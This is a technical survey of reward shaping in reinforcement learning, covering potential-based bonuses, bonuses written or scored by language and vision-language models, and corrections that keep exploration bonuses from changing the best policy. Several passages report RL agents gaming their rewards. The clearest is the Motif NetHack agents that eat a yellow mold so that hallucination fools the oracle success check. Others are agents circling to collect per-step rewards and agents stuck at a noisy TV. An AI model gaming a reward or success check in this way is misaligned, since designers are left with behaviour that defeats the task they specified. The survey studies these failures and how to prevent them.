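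The paper set γ to 1 inside the bonus because training was otherwise unstable, while the learner used 0.99. This mismatch adds 0.01 times the potential to the reward at every step. With the paper's weights, the extra reward is at most 0.06 per step, compared with up to 15 for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. The bias was probably small here, but the theorem no longer guaranteed the result.

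### Learning the potential from values

If a designer has many similar tasks, the agent can learn a potential on some of them and use it on the rest. Zou and colleagues trained a network on a set of tasks so that one learning step on a new task would bring its estimates close to that task's values. They then used its estimate of V as the potential, either keeping it fixed or continuing to adapt it. The tasks must share a state space but can have different actions. In one test, a potential learned with DQN, which needs a finite list of actions, also helped an agent with continuous actions.

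With only one task, the agent can use its own current value estimate. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, define the potential as

Φ(s) = η · max over a of Q(s, a)

where Q is the latest estimate and η sets the scale. The program computes the bonus just before each update, using current estimates at both ends of the transition. This requires changing one line of code in a standard DQN.

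The method was tested on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting and six scales from 0.5 to 10. With the best scale chosen for each game, the score improved by more than 10% in 21 games, including five where it more than doubled, but fell in six. Across all games, the median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level, and a scale of about 2 worked best overall. The per-game gains are somewhat inflated because, with only five runs each, the best of six settings will often beat a single baseline by luck.

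The method is proven to converge only for values of η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At the γ = 0.99 used for Atari, the upper limit is 0.005, about a hundredth of the smallest scale tested. Larger scales can fail. For example, if a state's only action leads to the goal, for a reward of 1, the learner moves its estimate V towards 1 − ηV. At η = 2, the estimates run 0, 1, −1, 3, −5 and diverge if each update replaces the old estimate completely, but they settle at 1/3 if each update covers only a tenth of the distance. Larger scales might therefore still work in practice, because the proof assumes complete replacement, whereas DQN changes its network in small steps.

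This may also explain why, to the surprise of Adamczyk and colleagues, the method worked much better with the current network's estimates than with those of the more stable delayed copy. The delayed copy stays fixed for many updates, so the network can move most of the way to an outdated target, which is closer to complete replacement.

When the method converges, the potential equals η/(1 + η) times the optimal values. The differences between actions in a state don't change, so the agent makes the same choices.

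But this potential contains no knowledge beyond what the agent has already learned. For the simplest method of estimating state values, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the bonus is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same factor. At η = 2, the learning rate triples. The equivalence is not exact for DQN, but some of the improvement may still come from faster updates, so a fair comparison would also tune the learning rate of the agent without a bonus. Before the agent has seen any reward, its value estimates contain little information about where to go, so the potential can't be expected to guide it to its first success.

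### Preferences of a vision-language model

An outside model can supply knowledge before the agent's first success. In a 2026 system, Müller and Kudenko derive the potential from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The agent first explores for 10,000 steps without guidance. After that, every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of images from the agent's experience and asks the model which image in each pair is closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer." It fits a score r to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model and defines

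Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^−r(s))

with a potential of zero in end states. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1.

The experiments covered seven simulated robot-arm tasks with five runs each, using small models with 8 and 16 billion parameters. For comparison, some runs added the learned score directly to the task reward. The table shows the share of the model's answers that were correct on a separate set of images, excluding answers that gave no preference. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%.

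| Task | Correct answers | Score used as a potential | Score added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Helped | Helped |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Helped | Hindered |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Helped | Hindered |
| Press button | 59.4% | Helped | Hindered |
| Open window | 54.7% | Helped | Helped |
| Open door | 48.5% | Helped slightly | Hindered |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | Helped slightly | Hindered |

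On the button task, the learned potential outperformed a hand-written dense reward that used information hidden from the agent. The model's errors were partly systematic. In the button, window, door and drawer tasks, it chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, although each pair appeared in both orders. This bias should partly average out because the program draws pairs in random order during training.

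The paper cites Devlin and Kudenko's theorem in support, but it isn't clear that the system meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem covers bonuses that keep the potential each state had when the agent arrived there, whereas the system recomputes the bonuses in its replay buffer after each refit. Recomputing them is safe only if the system updates the potential at both states of every transition.

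The published pseudocode covers recomputing the bonus in a single line, with no formula. It stores only the summed reward with each transition and keeps the images in a separate buffer. Recomputing a bonus requires the task reward and both images, so a working program must store more than the pseudocode shows. "Recompute" most naturally means recomputing the potentials at both ends of the transition, but only the code could confirm this. Even if both are recomputed, the learner's targets shift every 4,000 steps, which Müller and Kudenko acknowledge may hinder convergence.

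### Milestones judged by a language model

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model to judge how much of a task an agent has completed. The agents are language models that carry out household tasks and science experiments in the text-based environments ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. For each task, a model reads the description and one successful demonstration, then writes 4 to 10 intermediate milestones with values between 0 and 1. For example, "Pick up the cup" might have a value of 0.25. During training, a second model with fixed parameters reads the agent's history and picks the milestone the agent has reached. The value of that milestone is the potential.

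The seven tested models identified which of two histories showed more progress in 93% of cases on average. They picked the right milestone in 75%, compared with 15% to 20% for random guessing.

The resulting bonus, γΦ(next) − Φ(current), is added to the task reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Zhao and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. Their GRPO baseline used only the final outcome. These are the success rates, averaged over three runs:

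| Language model trained | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with bonus | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

The bonus improved success in all six comparisons, by 5 percentage points on average. But the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the potentials themselves, because the agents with the bonus also benefited from a demonstration of each task, through the milestones. The bonus version also gave each action its own score, while the baseline gave every action in an attempt the same one.

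The bonus does not preserve the best policies, although it looks potential-based. Its formula uses γ = 0.99, but the program sums rewards with a discount factor of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. Zhao and colleagues chose this mismatch so that the return would reward early and lasting progress, and they say the usual guarantee does not apply. The potential is also not zero at the end of an episode.

This can give a failed attempt a higher return than a successful one. An attempt that shows no progress until it succeeds on step 20 has a shaped return of 0.9405¹⁹ × (1 + 0.99) = 0.62. An attempt that reaches a milestone worth 0.9 on the first step, stays there and never finishes has a shaped return of about 0.75. The example is extreme, since a successful agent would normally pass some milestones on the way, and there is no sign in the measured success rates that such reversals did harm.

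### What a bad potential costs

Even when the theorem applies, a bad potential can make learning slower than it would be with no bonus. In the three-state task, suppose the potential is 1 in s₀ and 0 elsewhere, which discourages the agent from leaving the start. In s₀, "forward" then has an immediate shaped reward of −1, and "back" has −0.2. "Forward" is still the better choice, with a long-run value of −0.1 compared with −0.29 for "back", but the agent has to look two steps ahead to find this out.

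A Q-learning agent might start with a table of zeros, replace the old entry completely at each update, and always take the action with the highest entry. If its first trip happens to go straight to the end, the entry for "forward" in s₀ becomes −1. The agent then chooses "back" seven times before the entry for "back" falls below −1 and it tries "forward" again. With a potential of 10 in s₀, it chooses "back" 23 times, compared with at most once without the bonus. In a larger environment, the agent may have to unlearn an error like this in many states.

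Müller and Kudenko tested how wrong answers affect learning on the door task. They replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the correct answers and flipped a fixed share of them, and ran each setting 20 times. Answers that were at least 60% correct sped up learning, and higher accuracy helped more. When most answers were wrong, the agents tended to do worse early in training than agents without a bonus, but they still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong, and ended up ahead.

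Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bonus may have made exploration more efficient even though it pointed the wrong way. But the agents with a bonus also had a smaller replay buffer, with 200,000 transitions instead of 1,000,000. A smaller buffer discards old failures sooner, which could also have helped. The result therefore doesn't show that a completely misleading potential helps in the end. A designer can find out whether a potential speeds up learning by comparing it with training on the task reward alone, with every other setting the same.

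## Letting a language model write or score the bonus

A language model can also supply a bonus that is not a difference of potentials. The designer can ask the model to compare situations, fit a reward to its answers and add that reward directly to the task reward, or can have the model write the reward function as code. Either bonus can reward almost anything, but the proof that a potential-based bonus leaves the best policies unchanged no longer applies.

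### Motif: a bonus learned from comparisons

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) builds a bonus for NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The game displays a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of screens. Motif treats these messages as captions of what has just happened.

Motif used 500,000 pairs of observations from games played by an agent at successive stages of its training on the game score. For each pair, the language model Llama 2 read the two game messages, wrote down what it knew about NetHack, and chose the better message or neither, without needing to understand the screen or the agent's actions. A small network then learned a score r for each message with the Bradley-Terry model, where "neither" counted as half a vote for each message.

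The program normalises the scores, sets those below the median to zero and divides the rest by the cube of N, the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode:

bonus = r(message) / N³

Since 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is about 1.2, a message that repeats forever earns at most about 1.2 times the bonus for its first appearance. An agent can't collect much from one event the way the circling bicycle did, though it can still look for many different events. Without the division, agents fell into endless loops. The model favoured messages about armour and weapons, and the agents kept seeking out these objects although none of their available actions could use them.

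The agent trains on a weighted sum of this bonus and the game's own reward. When the task was to maximise the game score, agents trained on the bonus alone scored higher than agents trained on the score alone, and agents trained on the sum scored higher still. But the bonus contained information about the task, because the prompt included an instruction to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. A prompt without these hints worked well, but not as well.

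Agents trained only on the score hurried down to levels where the monsters were too strong for them. Agents trained on the bonus fought more and lived longer, and those trained on the sum of the two went down better prepared. Killing the pet that accompanies the player earns points, and agents trained on the score did so in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on the bonus.

In other tasks, the game rewarded the agent only for reaching a certain dungeon level. For levels 3 and 4, agents trained on this reward alone never succeeded, while agents trained on the sum of this reward and the bonus made substantial progress. A control bonus that gave every message the same value was not competitive, so the language model's preferences mattered.

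Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the bonus works because the model favours events that usually lead to progress. Opening a door earns no task reward by itself, but it often leads to new rooms. In this respect the bonus resembles a value function, which would also make a good potential. But Motif never subtracts the bonus later if the agent gains nothing from opening the door.

### Misalignment by composition

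The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. Agents trained on the sum succeeded in about 30% of episodes. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that the agents almost never left the first level.

The agents had learned to wait, often for thousands of turns, until they met a monster called a yellow mold, then kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so an agent that stayed near a monster without attacking it might eventually see it as the oracle. The success check depends only on how nearby characters appear, so it then counted the task as complete.

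Agents trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick. Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately produce unacceptable behaviour together.

This differs from the bicycle case, where the bonus outweighed the task reward. Here, finding the oracle gave a reward of 50 with a weight of 10, while the bonus had a weight of 0.1. The hallucinating agent collected the full task reward. The mistake was in the success check, and the bonus helped the agent learn to survive and fight well enough to exploit it. A potential-based bonus that helped it learn the same skills could have had the same result, because such a bonus preserves whatever policies are best for the task reward as programmed. The remedy is to correct the check. When the check also required that the agent not be hallucinating, agents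 trained on the sum still found the oracle, though less often.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. With a reworded prompt of nearly the same meaning, agents went down the dungeon to look for the oracle as intended. The two prompts had performed about equally well on the score task, so a designer who tested them only on that task would have had no reason to prefer one.

### Eureka and Text2Reward: code in place of the task reward

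*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward function removed. It writes 16 candidate functions, and the system trains a policy on each and scores the policies with a task measure, such as success rate. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate, its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 more. Each search has five rounds, and the system runs five searches per task.

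The generated code is the whole training reward. The task measure is not added to it and is used only to select among candidates and inform the next round. On 29 tasks, the selected rewards outperformed those written by human experts in 83% of cases.

Bahrpeyma classifies Text2Reward, a 2024 system by Xie and colleagues, in the same way. Text2Reward replaces the task reward with code that it generates from a description of the environment and revises after feedback. Neither system has a theorem linking the best policies under its generated reward to the best policies for the task.

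Selecting candidates by the task measure gives some protection, since a candidate that teaches a robot to run in circles will score badly and be dropped. But the search can only choose among the candidates it has tried. Bahrpeyma also warns that comparisons based on short training runs are sensitive to the random seed. If the task measure has a loophole, as the oracle check did, the search will favour code that leads agents to exploit it.

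### Code that adds to the task reward, and how it fails

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied generated code that keeps the task reward. Their main tests used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The generated function takes the task reward as input and returns the training reward. In the paper's examples, it starts from the task reward and adds bonuses. The interface doesn't require this, so a designer who wants a true sum should have the surrounding program add the bonuses to the task reward.

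With a basic prompt, they found two common kinds of failure:

- Reward flooding: small rewards at every step drown out the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.
- Misunderstanding the interface: the code reads fields that don't exist or misinterprets the action numbers, for instance by treating "turn left" as a move.

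Occasionally the bonuses were simply too small to help.

The repair loop trains an agent on the generated function for 500 episodes. If the agent succeeds in at least 95% of them, the function is ready. Otherwise, the program warns of reward hacking if the success rate is below 20% but the average shaped return is above 0.5, and warns that the bonus is too weak if both are below 0.1. The language model receives its old code, the results and any warnings, and writes a new version. After at most three repairs, a new agent trains on the final function for 3,000 episodes.

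In one run, the original function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The success rate in the short test was 29%. Over three repairs, the model removed the reward for holding the key, added and then removed exploration bonuses, and added a penalty for standing still. The final agent succeeded in 99% of episodes.

These are the average success rates over ten runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model:

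| Task | No bonus | First version of the code | After repair | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no bonus. On the other three tasks, the repaired bonus did better than the first version, but the comparison overstates the value of the feedback because the repair prompt, unlike the first prompt, also listed common failures to avoid.

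Wang and colleagues separated these effects on DoorKey 8×8 and KeyCorridor. When the model received only the numerical results and a request for something better, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the fixed list of common failures raised these rates to 87.6% and 70.7%. Adding the specific warnings raised them to 97.6% and 86.7%, as shown in the table, but this last gain could be due to chance.

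A stricter test gave the model the full interface and the list of failures from the start, and compared each first version with its own repaired version:

| Language model | DoorKey 8×8, before and after repair | KeyCorridor, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

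None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The better prompt also eliminated the interface errors. Another procedure tested two candidates, revised the better one twice using only the numerical results, and kept the best version. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, it did about as well as the repair loop. A designer should therefore put the full interface and the known failures in the first prompt, then test several candidates.

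The choice of candidate function can matter a great deal. In an experiment that trained agents with every combination of five generated functions and five random seeds, the function accounted for about 96% of the variance in success on DoorKey 8×8. On KeyCorridor, the estimate was 50%, with a very wide margin of error.

The automatic warning about reward hacking was less dependable. In a test with three runs per condition, removing it raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, probably because false alarms had led the model to change good code. On simulated running tasks, which have no success criterion, the program recorded a success rate of zero and a return of about 2,000, so it warned of hacking every time. The model then removed useful parts of the reward. A high shaped return is evidence of hacking only if the program also has a valid measure of success at the task.

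### When to trust a candidate during training

A reward that helps an agent early in training may guide it poorly later, so comparing candidates takes some care. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested when such comparisons become reliable. Their method copies a partly trained agent, including its critic and optimiser state, once for each candidate reward. Each copy trains briefly with its candidate in place of the current reward, and the method then scores all the copies on the same task measure. Because the copies start from the same point, differences in earlier experience can't distort the comparison.

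The main task was FrankaCabinet, in which a simulated robot arm opens a cabinet. The three candidate rewards were hand-designed: a dense reward for the early phase, a reward closer to the task for the later phase, and an alternative for the later phase. Wu and colleagues counted a comparison as reliable if the same candidate won at least 75% of repetitions and its lead was clearly above zero.

| Agent copied at checkpoint | 50 updates per copy | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
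|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | No | No | No | No |
| 1,000 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1,500 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | No | No | No | No |

They conclude that rankings become informative once the agent is competent enough. The table supports the warning about early comparisons, but it doesn't show that later ones stay reliable, since none passed at the last checkpoint. At checkpoint 1,500, the comparisons with 50 and 100 updates also produced a different winner from the one with 400, so a candidate that wins over a short stretch of training may be the wrong choice for a longer one.

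They also tested training on the early reward first and then switching to the later one. These are averages over eight runs on a success score:

| Training | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Later reward throughout, with extra training equal to the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Early reward for 50 epochs, then later reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
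| Early reward for 100 epochs, then later reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Switching after 50 epochs gave the best averages. It peaked higher than using the later reward throughout, but the runs varied so much that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.305). In a separate comparison of switching methods, eight runs that switched directly at epoch 50 peaked at only 0.18 on average. The schedule's benefit is therefore uncertain. It also isn't clear that the copying method would have found this schedule, since the earliest comparison in the table was at checkpoint 500 and was unreliable.

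Results with rewards written by a language model depended on the set of candidates. In one set, 50 epochs of the early reward raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639, and in another only from 0.145 to 0.207. The comparisons became less accurate with more candidates. On FrankaCabinet, they identified the best of three or five every time, but the best of ten only half the time.

A designer who uses this method should wait until the agent sometimes succeeds, compare a few candidate bonuses at a time, and check that the same one still wins when the copies of the agent train for longer. One of the options should be training on the task reward alone, with a budget that includes the resources used for the comparisons.

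### Asking for a free bonus or a potential

Alternatively, the model can write or score a potential, and ordinary code can compute the difference. In the key-and-door example, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent has the key, 0.45 once it has opened the door, and 0 at the end. With γ = 0.99, picking up the key gives a bonus of 0.198 and opening the door gives 0.2455. Each step spent holding the key in front of the closed door gives −0.002, whereas the original code gave 0.01. Reaching the goal gives −0.45, which brings the discounted total of the bonuses to zero for every finished episode.

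The potential still encourages the agent to reach the milestones, but the agent can't gain extra reward by holding the key. A reviewer only has to check that the potential is a function of the state (including the memory of having opened the door), that it is zero at the end, and that the surrounding program handles it correctly. An automatic test can check much of this by adding up the bonuses over finished episodes. If the language model can write any bonus code it likes, the reviewer has to look for every loop that might earn extra bonus, and no fixed number of test episodes can rule them all out.

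A free bonus can express preferences that a potential can't, such as permanently discouraging the agent from killing its pet, even if killing it earns points. But, as with keeping away from lava, that preference belongs in the task reward, where a person should review it. Motif's scores are hard to convert directly into a potential because they describe passing events. If the potential were the score of the current message, the agent would lose the bonus as soon as the message disappeared. The potential would have to depend on the history of messages.

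On most of Müller and Kudenko's robot tasks, the vision-language model's scores helped learning when used as a potential but hindered it when added directly. Wang and colleagues did not test a potential-based version of their generated code, so it is unclear whether code would show a similar difference.

A designer can also combine a potential with Eureka's selection method. The model could write several potentials, each of which would leave the best policies unchanged, and the designer could train an agent with each and keep the potential that gives the highest task return. Among the additive methods that change the bonus during training, Bahrpeyma found none that both chose the bonus by measured task performance and preserved the best policies exactly, though the theory allows a method to do both.

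## Correcting exploration bonuses so that they preserve the task

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching something new. Unlike most of the bonuses described so far, it does not need a person or a model to judge which situations are promising, so designers use it when nobody knows where the task reward is. Much of the literature calls it intrinsic reward or intrinsic motivation.

### Why novelty can hold an agent

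The simplest exploration bonus is based on visit counts. Each visit to state s adds a bonus of α/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits so far and α sets the scale, so the bonus shrinks with each visit. In large environments, where an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, the count covers groups of similar states. A prediction-error bonus is the current error of a network trained on the agent's experience. This error tends to be large in unfamiliar places. In a method called Curiosity, the network predicts features of the next observation from the current observation and the action. In random network distillation (RND), it predicts a second network's output for the current observation, and the second network's weights are random and fixed.

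An exploration bonus can change the best policy. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) worked out when a count bonus makes it worthwhile to stall in front of a goal with a reward of 1. One step of delay reduces the value of that reward by 1 − γ, while another visit to the same tile adds α/(n + 1) if the agent has already been there n times. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the delay loses 0.005, and the second, third and fourth visits add 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063. The agent therefore gains by stalling for three steps, after which the bonus is too small to make more delay worthwhile.

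A prediction-error bonus may never run out. If the environment contains a television that shows random pictures, the network can't learn to predict the next one, so the agent can earn the bonus forever by watching. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, reproduced this "noisy TV problem" in an environment with eight states and a task reward of 1 at the far end. In two states near the start, one action moved the agent to one of those two states at random. When the Curiosity bonus for this action averaged at least 1 per step, a Q-learning agent reliably stayed there and earned almost no task reward. A television that repeats a few pictures won't trap an agent that uses RND, but one with an endless supply of new pictures can.

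A smaller weight on the bonus reduces the distortion but also the exploration. Since 2015, several teams have tried to keep the bonus and cancel only its effect on which policy is best.

### Turning any reward into advice

The obvious way to correct an exploration bonus is to convert it into a potential-based one. This is hard to do by hand when the potentials depend on the action, because giving a good action a high potential can penalise the agent for taking it.

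Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2015, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The expert writes down the reward they would like to give, E(s, a), and the program finds a potential that produces it. The program learns Φ as a second value function, trained on the negative of the expert's reward:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β · [ −E(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

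Here β is a learning rate. The bonus is γ times the updated potential of the next pair minus the earlier potential of the current pair. Once Φ has converged, Φ(s, a) equals −E(s, a) plus γ times the expected potential of the next pair, so the bonus equals E(s, a) on average.

Behboudian and colleagues proved that starting Φ at zero is not enough to preserve the best policy. The bonuses summed from the first step telescope to −Φ₀(s, a), the initial potential of the first state and action, which is zero in this case. But the agent has to choose well at every step, and the bonuses summed from step t telescope to −Φ_t(s, a), the potential at that time, which is no longer zero.

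The same conclusion follows from the method's aim. If the bonus equals E on average, an agent that maximises the task reward plus the bonus is maximising R + E, which can have a different best policy from R.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the flaw on a 2 × 2 grid with a goal reward of 1, γ = 0.3, and advice that gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. An agent beside the goal earns a discounted return of 1 if it enters the goal, but 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, if it steps away and back forever. Averaged over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the shortest route, even when they explored more at the start.

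The corrected method adds the current Φ back at each choice, but it gains nothing from good advice. Φ learns from −E, so its value for the actions the expert recommends keeps falling. The value the agent adds back is therefore lower than the one used in earlier bonuses, and the difference biases the agent against the recommended action.

Their replacement, in which advice guides the choice of actions and then fades out, is policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns Q from the task reward only and learns Φ separately. It then picks the action with the highest

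Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where −Φ estimates the total advice still to come. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. In the small grid, PIES found the shortest route despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without any in a 20 × 20 grid and in cart-pole.

Behboudian and colleagues chose C separately for each kind of advice. In the small grid, the best value was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good, so the bad advice stopped affecting learning after about five episodes. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't set C this way.

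### Repaying the bonus at the end of the episode

The 2015 conversion also assumes that E stays the same during training, whereas an exploration bonus changes with everything the agent has seen. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a conversion that copes with this. Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus as usual and takes all of it back on the last step. In an episode with steps 0 to N − 1, the corrected bonus is

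F′_t = F_t before the last step

F′_{N−1} = −[ F₀/γ^{N−1} + F₁/γ^{N−2} + … + F_{N−2}/γ ]

The last step adds no bonus of its own. The powers of γ make a deduction larger the later it comes, so that after discounting it exactly cancels the earlier bonus. The bonus return of every finished episode is therefore zero.

The proof assumes that the bonus at each step doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Suppose the bonus from step 2 depended on the action at step 5. At step 5, the agent has already received that bonus but the correction has not yet subtracted it, so the agent would have a reason to choose the action that makes the subtracted amount smaller. Bonuses based on visit counts and prediction errors meet the assumption, but empowerment, which rewards states where the agent's actions have the most influence over what comes next, does not.

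Forbes and colleagues see the long delay before the correction cancels the bonus as an advantage. Designers usually want feedback to come quickly, but here the bonus can guide the agent until the agent learns that it has no net value.

Waiting until the end of the episode to deduct the bonuses can also mislead the agent. Exploration bonuses are nearly always positive, so the agent collects small rewards throughout the episode and then takes one large loss. It may learn that places near the end of an episode, often including the goal, are bad. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that both the bonuses and the final deduction average out to about zero.

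### Spreading the repayment over the episode

Nothing in the argument requires the agent to repay everything at once. In their longer 2024 paper, Forbes and colleagues generalised the idea to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM):

F′_t = F_t − sum over i ≤ t of [ m(t, i) · F_i / γ^{t−i} ]

Here m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that is subtracted at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and no part of a bonus may be subtracted before the agent receives it. PBIM is the special case in which all the subtraction happens on the last step. The simplest alternative subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner.

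Take an episode of three steps with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 0.81, 0.45 and 0.30.

| Step | Original bonus | Repaid at the end | Repaid one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.81/0.9 = −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −(0.81/0.81 + 0.45/0.9) = −1.50 | −0.45/0.9 = −0.50 |
| Discounted total | 1.46 | 0 | 0 |

In both corrected columns, the correction cancels the last bonus of 0.30 immediately. With a one-step delay, the agent receives roughly the change in novelty between consecutive steps. Moving into a more novel area still gives a positive net bonus, but staying there gives a slightly negative one.

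The main test was DoorKey, the grid task with a key, a locked door and a goal, in which an episode ends after at most 640 steps. Forbes and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million steps with a count bonus. These are the average episode lengths at the end of training with γ = 0.995, where about 36 steps is a good result and about 635 means that the agent almost never reached the goal:

| Bonus | α = 0.02 | α = 0.025 |
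|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Uncorrected | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, normalised | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 634.5 | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, normalised | 36.3 | 37.5 |

With the uncorrected bonus, the agent learned to reach the goal but took more steps than it needed, as the calculation about stalling predicts. Correcting the bonus with a delay of ten steps produced short routes in every version. It also required 1.2 to 1.5 million training steps, compared with 2.9 and 6.1 million for the uncorrected bonus.

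Each figure seems to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment, so the significance tests in the paper compare episodes, not independent runs. The unnormalised one-step version failed completely at α = 0.02 but gave the shortest route of all at α = 0.025, a difference that could easily come from luck in a single run.

A delay of ten steps isn't always the best choice either. Forbes and colleagues also tried the methods on a cliff-walking task that Q-learning solves without a bonus, to see whether the correction would stop the bonus from distracting the agent. Over ten runs with RND as the bonus, only the two one-step versions consistently took the shortest route of 13 steps. The unnormalised ten-step version took some of the longest routes.

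### Correcting with the agent's own value estimates

Cancelling a bonus with a later deduction is a problem in long episodes, because the required deduction grows exponentially with the delay. At γ = 0.99, a deduction made 100 steps after the bonus has to be 2.7 times as large as the bonus. After 4,500 steps, the factor is above 10¹⁹.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier corrections on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with such rare rewards that agents seldom score without an exploration bonus. The paper trained PPO agents with random network distillation (RND) and with each correction. With potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the agent received large penalties at the end of episodes, learned to always stand still, and never scored a point.

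They proposed a method named after the paper, ADOPS, which needs no repayment. It changes the bonus only when the bonus would reverse the agent's judgement of an action. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. From these, the program computes two advantages, each of which measures how much better an action is than the current policy's average in that state:

task advantage: A_R = Q_R(s, a) − V_R(s)

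bonus advantage: A_F = F + γV_F(s′) − V_F(s)

The correction follows from the sign of A_R:

- If A_R is negative but A_R + A_F is not, the program lowers the bonus until the sum is just below zero.
- If A_R is zero or positive but A_R + A_F is negative, it raises the bonus until the sum is zero.
- Otherwise it leaves the bonus alone.

Suppose an action has a task advantage of −0.1 and a bonus advantage of 0.4. These sum to 0.3, so the program lowers the bonus by slightly more than 0.3 to make the sum negative. If the task advantage were −0.5, the sum would already be negative, and the bonus could stay as it is.

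This allows bonuses that repayment would cancel. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward doubles every return, which doesn't change which policies are optimal. GRM would cancel this bonus, but Forbes and colleagues show that an ideal form of ADOPS, which uses the optimal values, would leave it unchanged.

The proof for the practical form assumes exact values under the current policy. It also assumes that training never settles on a policy that takes the worse of two actions when the two look equally good. Such ties are possible because, when the policy takes the worse action, the correction guarantees only that the better one looks no worse. A tie might leave the agent with no reason to switch. If the policy already takes the better action, the worse one always looks strictly worse. Forbes and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable because any exploration around a policy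 with such a tie would favour the better action.

The value estimates are poor early in training, so a variant called ADOPES phases in the correction with a weight that rises from 0 to 1. For comparison, an adapted version of PIES multiplies the exploration bonus itself by a weight that reaches zero halfway through training. The table compares final game scores with those of the uncorrected RND bonus.

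| Method | Runs | Result against uncorrected RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | 1 per version | Never scored |
| GRM, one-step delay | 10 per version | Lower (p = 0.009 normalised, p = 0.031 not) |
| PIES, adapted | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, but no significant difference reported |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

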